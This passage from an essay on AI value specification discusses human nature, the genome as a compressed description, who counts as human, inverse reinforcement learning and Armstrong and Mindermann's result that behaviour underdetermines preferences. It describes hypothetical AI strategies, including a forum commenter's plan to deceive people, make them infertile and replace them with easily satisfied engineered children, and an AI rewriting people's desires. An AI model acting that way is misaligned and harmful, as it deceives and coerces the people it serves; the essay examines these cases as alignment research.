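An essence in this sense is a set of internal properties that all members of a kind have and nothing else has. Gold has one, because every atom with 79 protons is a gold atom and no other atom is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Nature* explains why evolved species have no such essence. Some people lack legs, or the capacity for language, and are still human. No particular gene is common to everybody either. Even if a trait were universal today, mutation and recombination could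 change that in a later generation. A few traits, such as language and seeing oneself as a moral agent, might distinguish humans from every other animal on Earth, but beings elsewhere might have them too.

An organism is human because of its ancestry. Ramsey imagines a tree with branches grafted on from different fruit varieties. A small round fruit on the pear branch is an odd pear, and a fruit on the apple branch is an apple even if it looks and tastes like a pear. Shape and taste are good evidence of which branch a fruit grew on, but they don't determine what kind of fruit it is.

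Programmers could define humans by ancestry, as the organisms on a particular branch of the tree of life. This definition is short and fairly accurate, but it identifies people without describing them. A machine that protected the branch would have no reason to protect friendship, language or music as long as the organisms kept reproducing. The encyclopedia entry adds that descent from other members of the species is common to all sexual species, so it can't explain why humans differ from the rest.

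sbenthall probably had a different kind of essence in mind, namely whatever people could not lose without losing what makes humanity worth preserving. Hull's argument does not rule this out. Philosophers have long proposed rationality, and Kant was interested in human beings mainly as examples of rational beings. But an AI that protected rational beings as such might give no protection to newborn babies, and might be content with a world of rational machines. Ramsey objects to putting any ideal into the definition of a human, because humans would then be moral, say, only by stipulation. A designer could accept the stipulation, but would have to choose the ideal on moral grounds, since biology does not supply one.

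Several philosophers have answered Hull by rejecting the second premise and looking for a human nature that isn't an essence. Machery's *Plea for human nature* argues that one important notion of human nature is compatible with evolutionary biology. On this account, human nature consists of the traits that people commonly have because of evolution, and it can change over time. Machery's example is dark skin, which stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago if that is when skin colour began to vary. A description based on this account would leave out the traits people acquire by learning from one another, which include most of culture. According to an article published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes includes some kinds of social learning but counts only the mechanisms that underlie typical behaviour.

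Other accounts of human nature include more. Ramsey defines it as the pattern of traits within and across human lives, and rejects sorting traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. The pattern would include, for example, the tendency of people who were abused as children to be aggressive towards their own children. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz go further and identify human nature, in its explanatory sense, with the whole system of genes and surroundings that supports human development.

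A description that covers more has to be longer, and one based on Griffiths and Stotz's account would be close to sbenthall's record of everything. *Recent work on human nature* (2014) concludes that there are several legitimate concepts of human nature, each suited to a different scientific purpose. None of those purposes is to tell a machine what to preserve, and a good scientific account of human nature has to cover cruelty as well as kindness.

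### The genome as a description

The human genome seems to offer a short description of humanity without requiring anyone to choose what goes into it. If human values evolved, one might hope to find them there. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on the differences between individual brains, compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

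Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome with the brain it helps to build. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and at least $10^{3}$ connections per neuron. Naming the target of one connection among $10^{11}$ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections takes

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador estimates the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly high on these figures, though recording connection strengths would add a few bits per connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome is large enough to list every connection. The human genome is too small to do this, so it must instead contain rules that guide wiring during development. Zador calls the need to compress the brain's wiring into the genome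 the "genomic bottleneck".

Rules can encode a lot. Deer mice dig the style of burrow typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial neural networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 connection weights to recognise handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. A much smaller network served as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network.

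The researchers trained the large network on digits for a while, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, restarted the large network from the weights that the small one generated, and repeated the cycle. A genome with about 2,000 parameters, 322 times fewer than the large network, eventually produced a network that recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that heavily compressed networks of another type did as well as directly trained ones on its two test tasks.

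The ability did not carry over well to new tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues found that a network given the genome for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The genome for photographs did help with pictures of house numbers when the researchers passed on only the first two layers, but passing on the last two was worse than starting from random weights.

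These experiments are good evidence that a short file can hold a complicated ability. They are weaker evidence that anyone could write a short file of human values, because the search that produced the files in the experiments used the correct label for every training image, and nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for human values.

#### What the genome leaves out

The 775-megabyte genome is a short description of a person only for a system that can turn it into one. A computer that did so would have to reproduce the effects of an egg cell, a womb and a childhood, none of which are included in the genome.

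The encyclopedia entry *Human Nature* gives several reasons to doubt that the genome is a blueprint. DNA's effects depend on the cell around it, and the cell responds to the body's surroundings, including other people. A newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size and keeps growing at the fetal rate for a year, while the infant can already see and hear. The zoologist Adolf Portmann called the care infants need during this time a "social uterus". Rational planning, which Aristotle's followers regarded as the defining human trait, seems to depend so heavily on teaching and social support that the philosopher Kim Sterelny denies it is genetically programmed.

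Even simple perception depends on where a person grows up. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Researchers in the 1960s measured the illusion's strength in 16 societies by lengthening one line until people judged the two equal. For American undergraduates, that line had to be about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. One suggested cause of the illusion is growing up among the straight edges and corners of modern buildings.

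Zador describes an innate scaffolding that learning fills with content. A young rat forms a map of space the first time it explores outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on where it goes. Similarly, human genes may prepare a child to learn a language, but they don't encode Finnish or the child's attachment to its grandmother.

Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) extends this argument to values. Engineers who want an AI to care about trees can't write code in advance that detects its concept of a tree, because nobody knows before training where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take. Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle with a concept such as death. A child's brain learns the concept in an unpredictable location, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.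 The same applies to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or having lower status than someone else.

The genome can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because the nerves from the eye are in predictable places. It could wire a detector for cute faces to the brain's reward system. Turner infers that most human values come from fairly simple inborn mechanisms and a lot of learning.

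Turner argues that people blind from birth have a very different brain layout and still care about others. This answers the possible objection that brains develop in a regular order, so the concept of a person always ends up in the same place relative to the areas for edges and shapes. Turner first put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought below 4%, then raised it to 8% and later lowered it to 3%.

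Those numbers seem to reflect too much confidence. One commenter pointed out that long before animals had complex brains, they used chemical and bodily control systems to pursue food and avoid danger, and these systems still operate. Genes could connect learned concepts to the body's signals of hunger, arousal or fear without first having to find those concepts. Another commenter cited imprinting, in which a crude inborn detector only has to pick out roughly the right target early in life, and learning then replaces it with something better. These routes would let genes influence quite specific values, but they still depend on a body and a normal upbringing, so most of Turner's conclusion about what a description must include still holds.

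Evidence from behaviour genetics also suggests that values run in families for genetic reasons. *The heritability of human values* applies this evidence to shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope's wider account of values. But a heritable difference in values doesn't require a gene that encodes a value. A gene that made novelty more rewarding could make people love adventure without encoding anything about adventure.

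An AI given only the human genome would have a description of only part of what produces beings who acquire values. The rest is a human environment, and describing that would again require much of sbenthall's enormous record.

### Who counts as human?

Even for the smaller task of recognising people, a definition based on the genome might get some cases wrong. In an online discussion of how to define humans for an AI, one participant suggested counting everyone who is genetically human at the start, together with their naturally produced descendants, and adding some constraints to rule out manipulation. Another objected that this might count a molar pregnancy, in which abnormal tissue grows in place of a healthy fetus, as a person. It might also count identical twins as one person, since they have the same genome, and a chimera, whose body contains cells from two embryos, as two.

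The first participant then suggested including only the people alive at the start. This is simpler, but it doesn't protect anyone born later. The AI would also have to recognise each person as the same individual years afterwards, without treating shed skin cells or an amputated limb as that person. A genetic test would wrongly identify a clone as the original person.

The objector preferred to rely on the detailed models of people that a superintelligent AI would build anyway in order to predict them. The AI's makers might use those models to define what a human is, or borrow whatever method the AI uses to recognise one. The objector conceded that a rough way of identifying people is safer than a rough model of them, and favoured the model only if it was thorough. Borrowing the AI's models would save the programmers work. But an AI can predict what will happen to an embryo, or to a patient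 in a permanent coma, without deciding whether either is a person, so a model built for prediction may not contain the distinctions that matter most to people.

Definitions of humanity differ most over uploads, which are working copies of a brain on a computer. sbenthall was willing to count them as long as the processes in the brain continued. An upload has no DNA and no place in the network of human reproduction, so a definition based on genes or ancestry excludes it. An AI using such a definition could delete a million uploads without harming anyone it counted as human. A definition based on mental processes includes uploads, but an AI using it might copy everyone and dispose of the originals. Thoughtful people disagree about whether that would be murder, and the programmers would have to take a side.

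Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) shows the danger of defining "human" too narrowly. Asimov's robots must not harm humans. The inhabitants of the planet Solaria have built robots that count only people with a Solarian accent as human, so these robots can kill anyone else without breaking the rule.

Descendants are harder still, because people may want them to be different. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude on a constitution, a long document that describes how Claude should behave. In 2026 a forum writer proposed additions based on evolutionary biology, in which the AI declares that it loves humanity and will not kill the species. A commenter replied with a plan that seemed to satisfy the draft. The AI could make everybody infertile but immortal, convince them that they needed the AI to solve the fertility problem, and then mass-produce genetically modified children whose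 preferences were easier to satisfy.

The writer protested that this would replace the human species and leave everyone now alive without descendants. The commenter answered that the two of them had not properly defined "human". The new children could have children with existing people, and a suitable reshuffling of existing genes could have produced them naturally, so biologically they would belong to the same species. Hull was even more permissive, and thought an organism made by scientists might count as human if it had offspring with ordinary humans.

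The commenter also offered a gentler version, which Claude had helped to devise. Parents freely choose embryos on an AI's advice, and over three or four generations the population becomes less aggressive and easier to cooperate with. The writer thought this was starting to sound acceptable. Both versions could end with much the same population, so a definition of the species does not distinguish them. They differ in whether people were deceived or forced, and in how much of their character people would be willing to see change, so a description would need to cover these things as well as the boundaries of the species.

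### Whose values count?

A record of all human beings contains all their disagreements. Even the instruction to avoid harm means different things to different people. Heylighen asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion all count as harmful to human life, and whether an AI should then refuse to tell people how to obtain them. Recording everybody's opinion does not answer such questions, because the AI still needs a way to get from many opinions to one action.

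People who value the same things may still disagree about how much each one matters, and so may make opposite choices. Heylighen gives the example of a shopper who cares about both sustainability and safety. Most people couldn't say whether sustainability is three times as important as safety, or one and a half times, or whether its importance depends on how safe the product already is.

Voting doesn't always settle what a group wants, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a town can build a park, a school or a road. Ann prefers them in that order. Ben prefers the school, then the road, then the park, and Carla prefers the road, then the park, then the school. Two of the three prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. An AI could know all three rankings and still not know what to build. It would need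 a further rule, and Ann, Ben and Carla might well disagree about that too.

The choice of whom to include can determine the outcome. If the description covers only people alive when the AI starts, it gives their opinions a permanent advantage over those of later generations. A similar description from a few centuries ago would have included widespread acceptance of slavery. Including more beings is also difficult. The proposed additions to Claude's constitution note that if each ant and bee counted as much as a person, the insects' interests would outweigh everyone else's. Psychologists and biologists can report who cares about whom, but deciding how much each being should count is a moral choice.

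### Can any specification be complete?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that the search for a complete description is hopeless, at least for harm. The paper claims to prove this using information theory. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations into harmful and harmless, and $S$ the specification that designers give to an AI. The entropy $H(O)$ measures how uncertain someone is about the true classification before seeing the specification. The mutual information $I(O;S)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that whenever harm is external to the specification,

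$$I(O;S) < H(O).$$

The specification therefore always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. Young proposes measuring safety by the ratio $I(O;S)/H(O)$, which would be 1 for a perfect specification and lower for every real one.

The paper only sketches a proof, in two steps. First, $O$ is external to the system, so it contains information that the specification lacks. Second, a perfect specification would determine $O$ completely, so no specification is perfect. The first step assumes the conclusion, because something can be external to a description without containing any information that the description lacks. For example, the result of a fair coin toss is external to the notebook where somebody records it, but the notebook removes all uncertainty about the result, so $I(O;S) = H(O) = 1$ bit.

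The standard identity

$$I(O;S) = H(O) - H(O|S)$$

makes the assumption plain. The inequality is strict only if $H(O|S)$, the uncertainty that remains after reading the specification, is greater than zero. To assume that the specification lacks information about harm is to assume that some uncertainty remains. If there were only twenty possible situations, a list of twenty correct labels would be a complete specification. The real world has far too many situations to list, which is a strong practical reason to expect gaps, but the theorem does not depend on their number.

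Young also defines the "semantic entropy" of a word as the entropy of a probability distribution over its possible meanings. If half of all people use "harm" only for physical injury and the other half include distress, the word has one bit of semantic entropy. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment if this quantity is above zero, arguing that because there is uncertainty about harm, no specification can remove all of it. The coin is also a counterexample to this inference, because recording its result removed the uncertainty about it.

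Young suggests estimating $H(O)$ from how much people disagree when they label situations as harmful, but disagreement among people isn't the same as missing information. In one illustration, people's labels for 1,000 medical triage cases have an entropy of 0.8 bits, the AI's predictions capture 0.4 bits, and the remaining 0.4 counts as a failure of alignment. But if doctors are evenly split over whether to treat one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries, an AI could know exactly which doctor holds which view, and why, and still lack a decision about which view to follow.

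Young acknowledges that the proof rests on assumptions about external reference that others could challenge, and that sorting everything into harmful and harmless ignores degrees of harm. Young recommends building AI systems that recognise when they are uncertain, and keeping people in a position to oversee them. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem, because the number of possible situations and the disagreements about who counts are reason enough to follow it.

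## Would a complete description of humans reveal what they value?

Suppose the programmers obtain a perfect $h$, including every brain, habit and custom. It may well contain human values, as sbenthall argued, but to act on them, an AI has to tell them apart from people's blunders, bad habits and false beliefs.

Predicting what people do doesn't reveal which of their actions are mistakes. Given enough of a chess beginner's games, a program could learn to predict the beginner's next move, but if it played the moves it predicted, it would play just as badly. To give useful advice, it would have to identify which moves were blunders. That is easy in chess because everybody knows the aim is checkmate, but nobody has a comparable rule for a human life.

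### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a version of the problem without the practical obstacles. He assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real engineers have far less to work with, but he thinks it is still wide open. A perfect $h$ would contain at least as much information as the table, since a powerful enough computer could use it to simulate the person and record the responses.

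Engineers can already infer goals in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave fairly rationally and make simple errors. Christiano doubts that the same methods will work for designing a city or running a company. People will eventually want AI systems that make better decisions than human experts, but the usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, leads only to imitation. To do better than a person, an AI needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can tell which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" and expects it to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the human brain is optimising for would probably not help, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their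 behalf.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual technical approach. It works backwards from behaviour to a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Most versions assume that people choose well apart from random slips. These slips average out over many observations, but habits don't. Suppose a program assumes that people pick the worse of two options one time in five. Each time a dieter eats a slice of cake, that choice is four times as likely if the dieter prefers cake as if the dieter prefers to go without. After ten slices, the odds that the dieter prefers cake have grown by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million, and more slices would raise them further.

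Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. The data also creates a separate risk, because an AI that can predict people is more powerful whatever its goals are, and one that knows people's irrationalities can exploit them. A perfect $h$ would let an AI predict people and exploit their irrationalities even if it never found their values.

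Even if people never made mistakes, their behaviour would leave some ambiguity about what they value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour determines only the differences in value between the available actions, so many sets of payoffs fit the same choices. Researchers narrow the range by assuming, for example, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The ambiguity is often tolerable because some predictions about changed circumstances are the same whichever payoffs one picks.

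### One behaviour, many explanations

The ambiguity is much worse when people are irrational in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a planner $p$ applied to a reward function $R$. The reward function gives how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. The result is a policy $\pi$, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

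$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The AI knows a person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly and has to work out the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$ behind it. But any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. An observer can therefore attribute any wants to anyone, as long as the observer also assumes the person is incompetent in the right way at satisfying them.

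An AI that guesses wrong about what a person wants can do very badly. Suppose that under some reward function $R$, the AI's best possible policy scores $B$, its worst scores $W$, and the one it follows scores $v$. If $R$ is what the person wants, the AI falls short of the best by $B - v$. If the person wants exactly the opposite, it falls short by $v - W$. These shortfalls add up to $B - W$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. An AI that can't rule out any reward function therefore risks at least half of the worst possible loss, whatever policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

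Suppose Dana, who is on a diet, leaves the cake on the shelf at the supermarket but eats it at parties, where it is within reach. The table compares the ordinary explanation of this behavior with the three "degenerate" ones that Armstrong and Mindermann construct. Any action not listed in the table has a reward of 0.

| Planner | Reward | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: takes the best option, except when cake is within reach | +1 for going without cake in either place | Ask the host to move the cake |
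| Fully rational: always takes the best option | +1 for leaving cake in the shop, +1 for eating it at parties | Leave things as they are |
| Fully anti-rational: always takes the worst option | −1 for leaving cake in the shop, −1 for eating it at parties | Buy Dana cake, and take it away at parties |
| Indifferent: follows fixed habits whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour but imply very different kinds of help. The three degenerate pairs can be built for any behaviour, however long and complicated. The rational pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational pair reverses the signs. The indifferent pair's planner has the behaviour written into it and produces it whatever the reward is.

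Asking Dana whether the cake was a mistake doesn't settle the matter, because the answer is one more piece of behaviour. A rational Dana might say yes because it goes down well with friends. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that the result still holds if the AI has the complete behaviour of every human and everything people have written. One of the simplest explanations is that people are always rational and write for effect, like a dishonest politician giving a speech.

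A complete policy also covers what people would do after manipulative propaganda, a drug injection or coercive brain surgery. If we interpret people as fully rational, whatever they do in those states is what they want while in them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI that assigns even a small probability to this interpretation may expect a higher score from altering people than from serving them, because it can give them new desires that are easy to satisfy.

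### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior doesn't reveal what they value. Scientists often have several explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $C$ as before.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the behaviour by applying one to the other, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A degenerate pair consists of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. For some small constant $c$ that depends on the programming language,

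$$C(p,R) \ge C(\pi) - c \quad \text{for every pair that fits,}$$

$$C(p,R) \le C(\pi) + c \quad \text{for the degenerate pairs.}$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore within $2c$ of the simplest explanation there could be.

The ordinary explanation seems to need much more information, because it has to include the form and size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the ordinary explanation has to include how much stronger, and for whom. Under the fully rational explanation, no behaviour is a mistake, so there are no biases to describe, and a preference for simplicity may favour it.

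Banning the three degenerate pairs by name doesn't help much, because someone could mix them in endless ways, for example by treating a person as indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of simplicity that count running time as well as length, and find that similar constructions defeat those too.

The argument has a gap, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are simple but only conjecture that the ordinary pair is more complex. They support the conjecture by observing that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of survey questions, and that thousands of years of thought have not produced a simple theory of human rationality. These are good reasons to think that the ordinary pair is complex, but weaker reasons to think that it is more complex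 than human behaviour, which is itself enormously complex.

Goals can also make behaviour shorter to describe. A commenter on one of Armstrong's later posts gave the example of hockey teams switching sides for the second period. Every player starts skating the other way, and an observer who knows what the players want can explain this in a sentence. If human behaviour as a whole were like that, the ordinary pair might be the shortest way to generate it, with the degenerate pairs a few bits longer. Physicists could in principle use a similar construction, describing the universe by initial conditions that list every event in history and laws that do nothing, but this doesn't trouble them.

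The comparison with physics breaks down, though, because of what the AI does with its answer. Physicists mostly want predictions, and two errors that cancel out don't spoil a prediction. An AI is supposed to keep the reward and replace the human planner with its own better one, so the errors no longer cancel. Take any pair that fits, reverse the reward, and have the planner reverse it back, by defining $-p$ so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

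$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

This version produces the same behaviour and adds only a few bits of complexity, but its values are exactly the opposite. Dana now longs for cake, perversely refuses it in shops, and gets some at parties only because the perversity lapses when cake is within reach. Even if the ordinary pair is among the simplest, so is its opposite. This part of the result does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an AI can't safely rely on simplicity alone.

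### Supplying the missing assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue them. If people have such assumptions, they can try to give them to an AI.

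Armstrong suggests starting with a few labelled examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". In an optimistic scenario, these examples are enough for the AI to understand what a preference is. It could then read psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias as information about people instead of as more behaviour to predict, and work out the rest from them.

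In a pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. *Three anchorings* describes three cases in which changing one detail changes how people price chocolates. The effect is clearly a bias when the detail is a number people have just heard, clearly a preference when it is the taste, and debatable when it involves attitude. Yet the three cases are formally very similar. The brain also reuses its machinery, as when moral ideas about purity draw on the emotion of disgust. An AI might therefore sort the labelled cases correctly but go badly wrong on others. Greater intelligence would not help if the categories are poorly defined.

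The commenter Sammy Martin proposed using fewer labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated views. If the same preferences lie behind both, the differences should reveal some of the biases. For Dana, this gives the ordinary answer, because Dana approves of going without cake. The method still requires an assumption about whether to trust actions or approval, and people sometimes approve of things only for show.

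Another possible assumption is that people improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that infers someone's preferences by watching them start out choosing badly and gradually learn. They prove guarantees for several inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The assumption fits someone learning to drive much better than it fits Dana, who may keep eating cake at parties for forty years.

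The optimistic scenario seems quite plausible for everyday wants. Children learn to work out what other people want without studying decision theory, although they have human brains to do it with. The scenario is less plausible for contested cases, where people's own assumptions differ and an AI would have to choose among several incompatible sets of assumptions.

### Looking inside the brain

A perfect $h$ contains brains as well as behaviour, and the inner workings can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her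 reward in one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other, but she calls in both.

Someone who could read the program in Alice's head might tell the two versions apart. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. But this only works if the reader knows that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and neurons have no labels.

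Armstrong develops this point in *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*. Black-box access means knowing what a system does in every situation, and white-box access means also seeing its mechanism. Someone with white-box access still has to decide which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. The degenerate answers are possible here too, because one can call nearly the whole brain an "action selector" and reduce the preferences to a wire that passes signals through. That labelling is even simpler than the sensible one, since it needs fewer boundaries.

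More assumptions about preferences can rule out the silly labellings. For instance, preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in them tend to accompany personal crises. A commenter asked what happens if no part of the mechanism corresponds to preferences, and "preference" is only a way for onlookers to interpret it. Armstrong agreed that it is an interpretation, though perhaps a natural one once carefully defined. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because that helps to predict it. An AI would look for preferences in order to satisfy them, so good predictions are not enough to show that it has found the right ones.

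#### Sotala's definition of values

Economists usually define a person's preferences by the choices they make, and ignore the mental processes behind those choices. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) says he thinks this leaves out too much. In one experiment, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would get the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five. If their choices defined their preferences, this would mean that they wanted fewer treats.

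A purely behavioural definition also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that landowners owned everything above their land. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. A list of earlier preferences about land would not have predicted that decision, but somebody who knew why people cared about owning land might have.

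Sotala starts from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. A reward is what an agent gets now, while the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Sotala describes human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain records this value at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries.

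There is some evidence that affect behaves as this account requires. It spreads from an event to whatever led up to it, so someone assaulted on a street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there. Affect also varies with need. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but rats that are short of salt start to want it even before they have tasted it in that state and found that they now like it.

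A value-learning AI would first find out what a person's brain treats as rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. Before changing anything in the person's mind, it would have to check whether the change was acceptable under the person's present values.

In Dana's case, such an AI could look for signs of enjoyment. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and interventions can suppress one without the other. If Dana craves cake at parties but barely enjoys it, and feels bad about being someone who breaks diets, the ordinary explanation looks right. The case is less clear if she enjoys it enormously.

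The definition is progress because it gives researchers something to search for in a brain, but it still requires normative assumptions. Sotala gives more weight to liking than to wanting because liking seems closer to what truly matters to us, and calls this a preliminary conjecture. This is a judgment about which brain processes an AI should serve, and no brain scan could confirm it. Sotala also grants that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, that it doesn't fully explain inner conflict, and that the brain may contain several separate learning systems. A person's values can also contradict one another, and the order in which they think through the conflicts might determine what they conclude. An AI could therefore have a perfect description of Dana's feelings and still find no single answer to what Dana values.

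### What people value and what they should value

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Both gaps need an extra premise to close them, but the questions are different. Whether Dana wants the cake is a question about Dana, even if answering it takes some interpretation. The answer doesn't settle whether she should have it or whether an AI should help.

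Someone might enjoy humiliating other people and continue to endorse this calmly, with full knowledge of the facts. An accurate account of that person's values would have to include the cruelty, and an AI that had the account would still need a reason to promote or ignore the cruelty. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the normative problem of choosing the target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people in fact want. Großmann adds that the target changes over time, partly because AI systems influence what people want.

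Common definitions of preference don't clearly separate preferences from biases. *What are biases, anyway?* cites one from the literature on nudging, which defines people's preferences as the choices they would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and perfect self-control. Nobody has ever chosen under those conditions, so even a complete record of people's choices would contain no examples. An AI would have to extrapolate, and whoever designs the extrapolation has to decide which changes would improve a person's judgment and which would replace it with someone else's. Defining preferences as what remains once biases are removed is circular, because a bias is usually defined as whatever leads people away from their preferences.

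### How much must be added to the record?

If an AI already has $h$, its designers need to supply only as much information as the conditional complexity of human values given $h$. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong takes the theorem to show that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, and that the extra information has to come from the normative assumptions.

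The extra information needed could be quite small. Telling a reward from its opposite takes one bit. Armstrong works out a slightly larger case in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*. A buyer bids €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. Hearing the number 60 beforehand raises either bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. This may be anchoring, or the buyer may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The buyer may also prefer dark chocolate, but the word "sweet" adds €10 to the bid for milk and the word "sour" takes €10 off the bid for dark. Armstrong lists six combinations of preference and bias that produce identical bids, and choosing among them takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits.

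Further experiments could narrow the list. If the buyer could choose which number to hear, one who enjoyed matching it would ask for 0 and enjoy a low price, while one who knew about anchoring might ask for the number they already meant to bid. Armstrong replies that someone could always add another odd desire to explain the result, and that such a desire looks odd only to an observer who assumes that people want money and dislike being fooled. This is correct, but those assumptions can be stated briefly and hardly anyone disputes them.

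For an AI that already understands human concepts, Armstrong suggests that the instruction might be as brief as "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true", which is 632 bits at eight bits per character. For an AI that has only raw brain data, the designers might point to the machinery that people use to read one another, which must be somewhere in $h$ because it is in people's heads. Even if that machinery were a million connections scattered at random through the brain, picking them out would take only about 3.5 megabytes, using the same kind of count as for the important features in a long record. Settling a thousand disputed yes-or-no questions about what counts as a bias would add only a thousand bits, though somebody would have to decide them.

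These figures are tiny compared with the size of a full list of one brain's wiring. But the designers could not check their addition by testing its predictions against $h$, because the wrong additions fit the record as well as the right one does.

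## Can designers avoid writing the description?

Designers who can't write down what people value might still be able to refer to it. "The number of fish in the sea at noon today" refers to an exact number that nobody knows. Similarly, an objective function could refer to whatever people would want after careful thought, and leave the AI to find out what that is. This approach, called indirect normativity, gives the AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. A different plan is to give the AI no human values and have it carry out instructions, so that the people instructing it supply the values.

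Either plan, if it worked, would weaken VAuroch's startup argument, because the AI could start running before the full description existed. But the AI would still need at least a short reference at startup, and that can pick out the wrong thing as easily as a long description can.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the best-known proposal of this kind with an example. Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, which is roughly what he would choose without certain mistakes and limitations.

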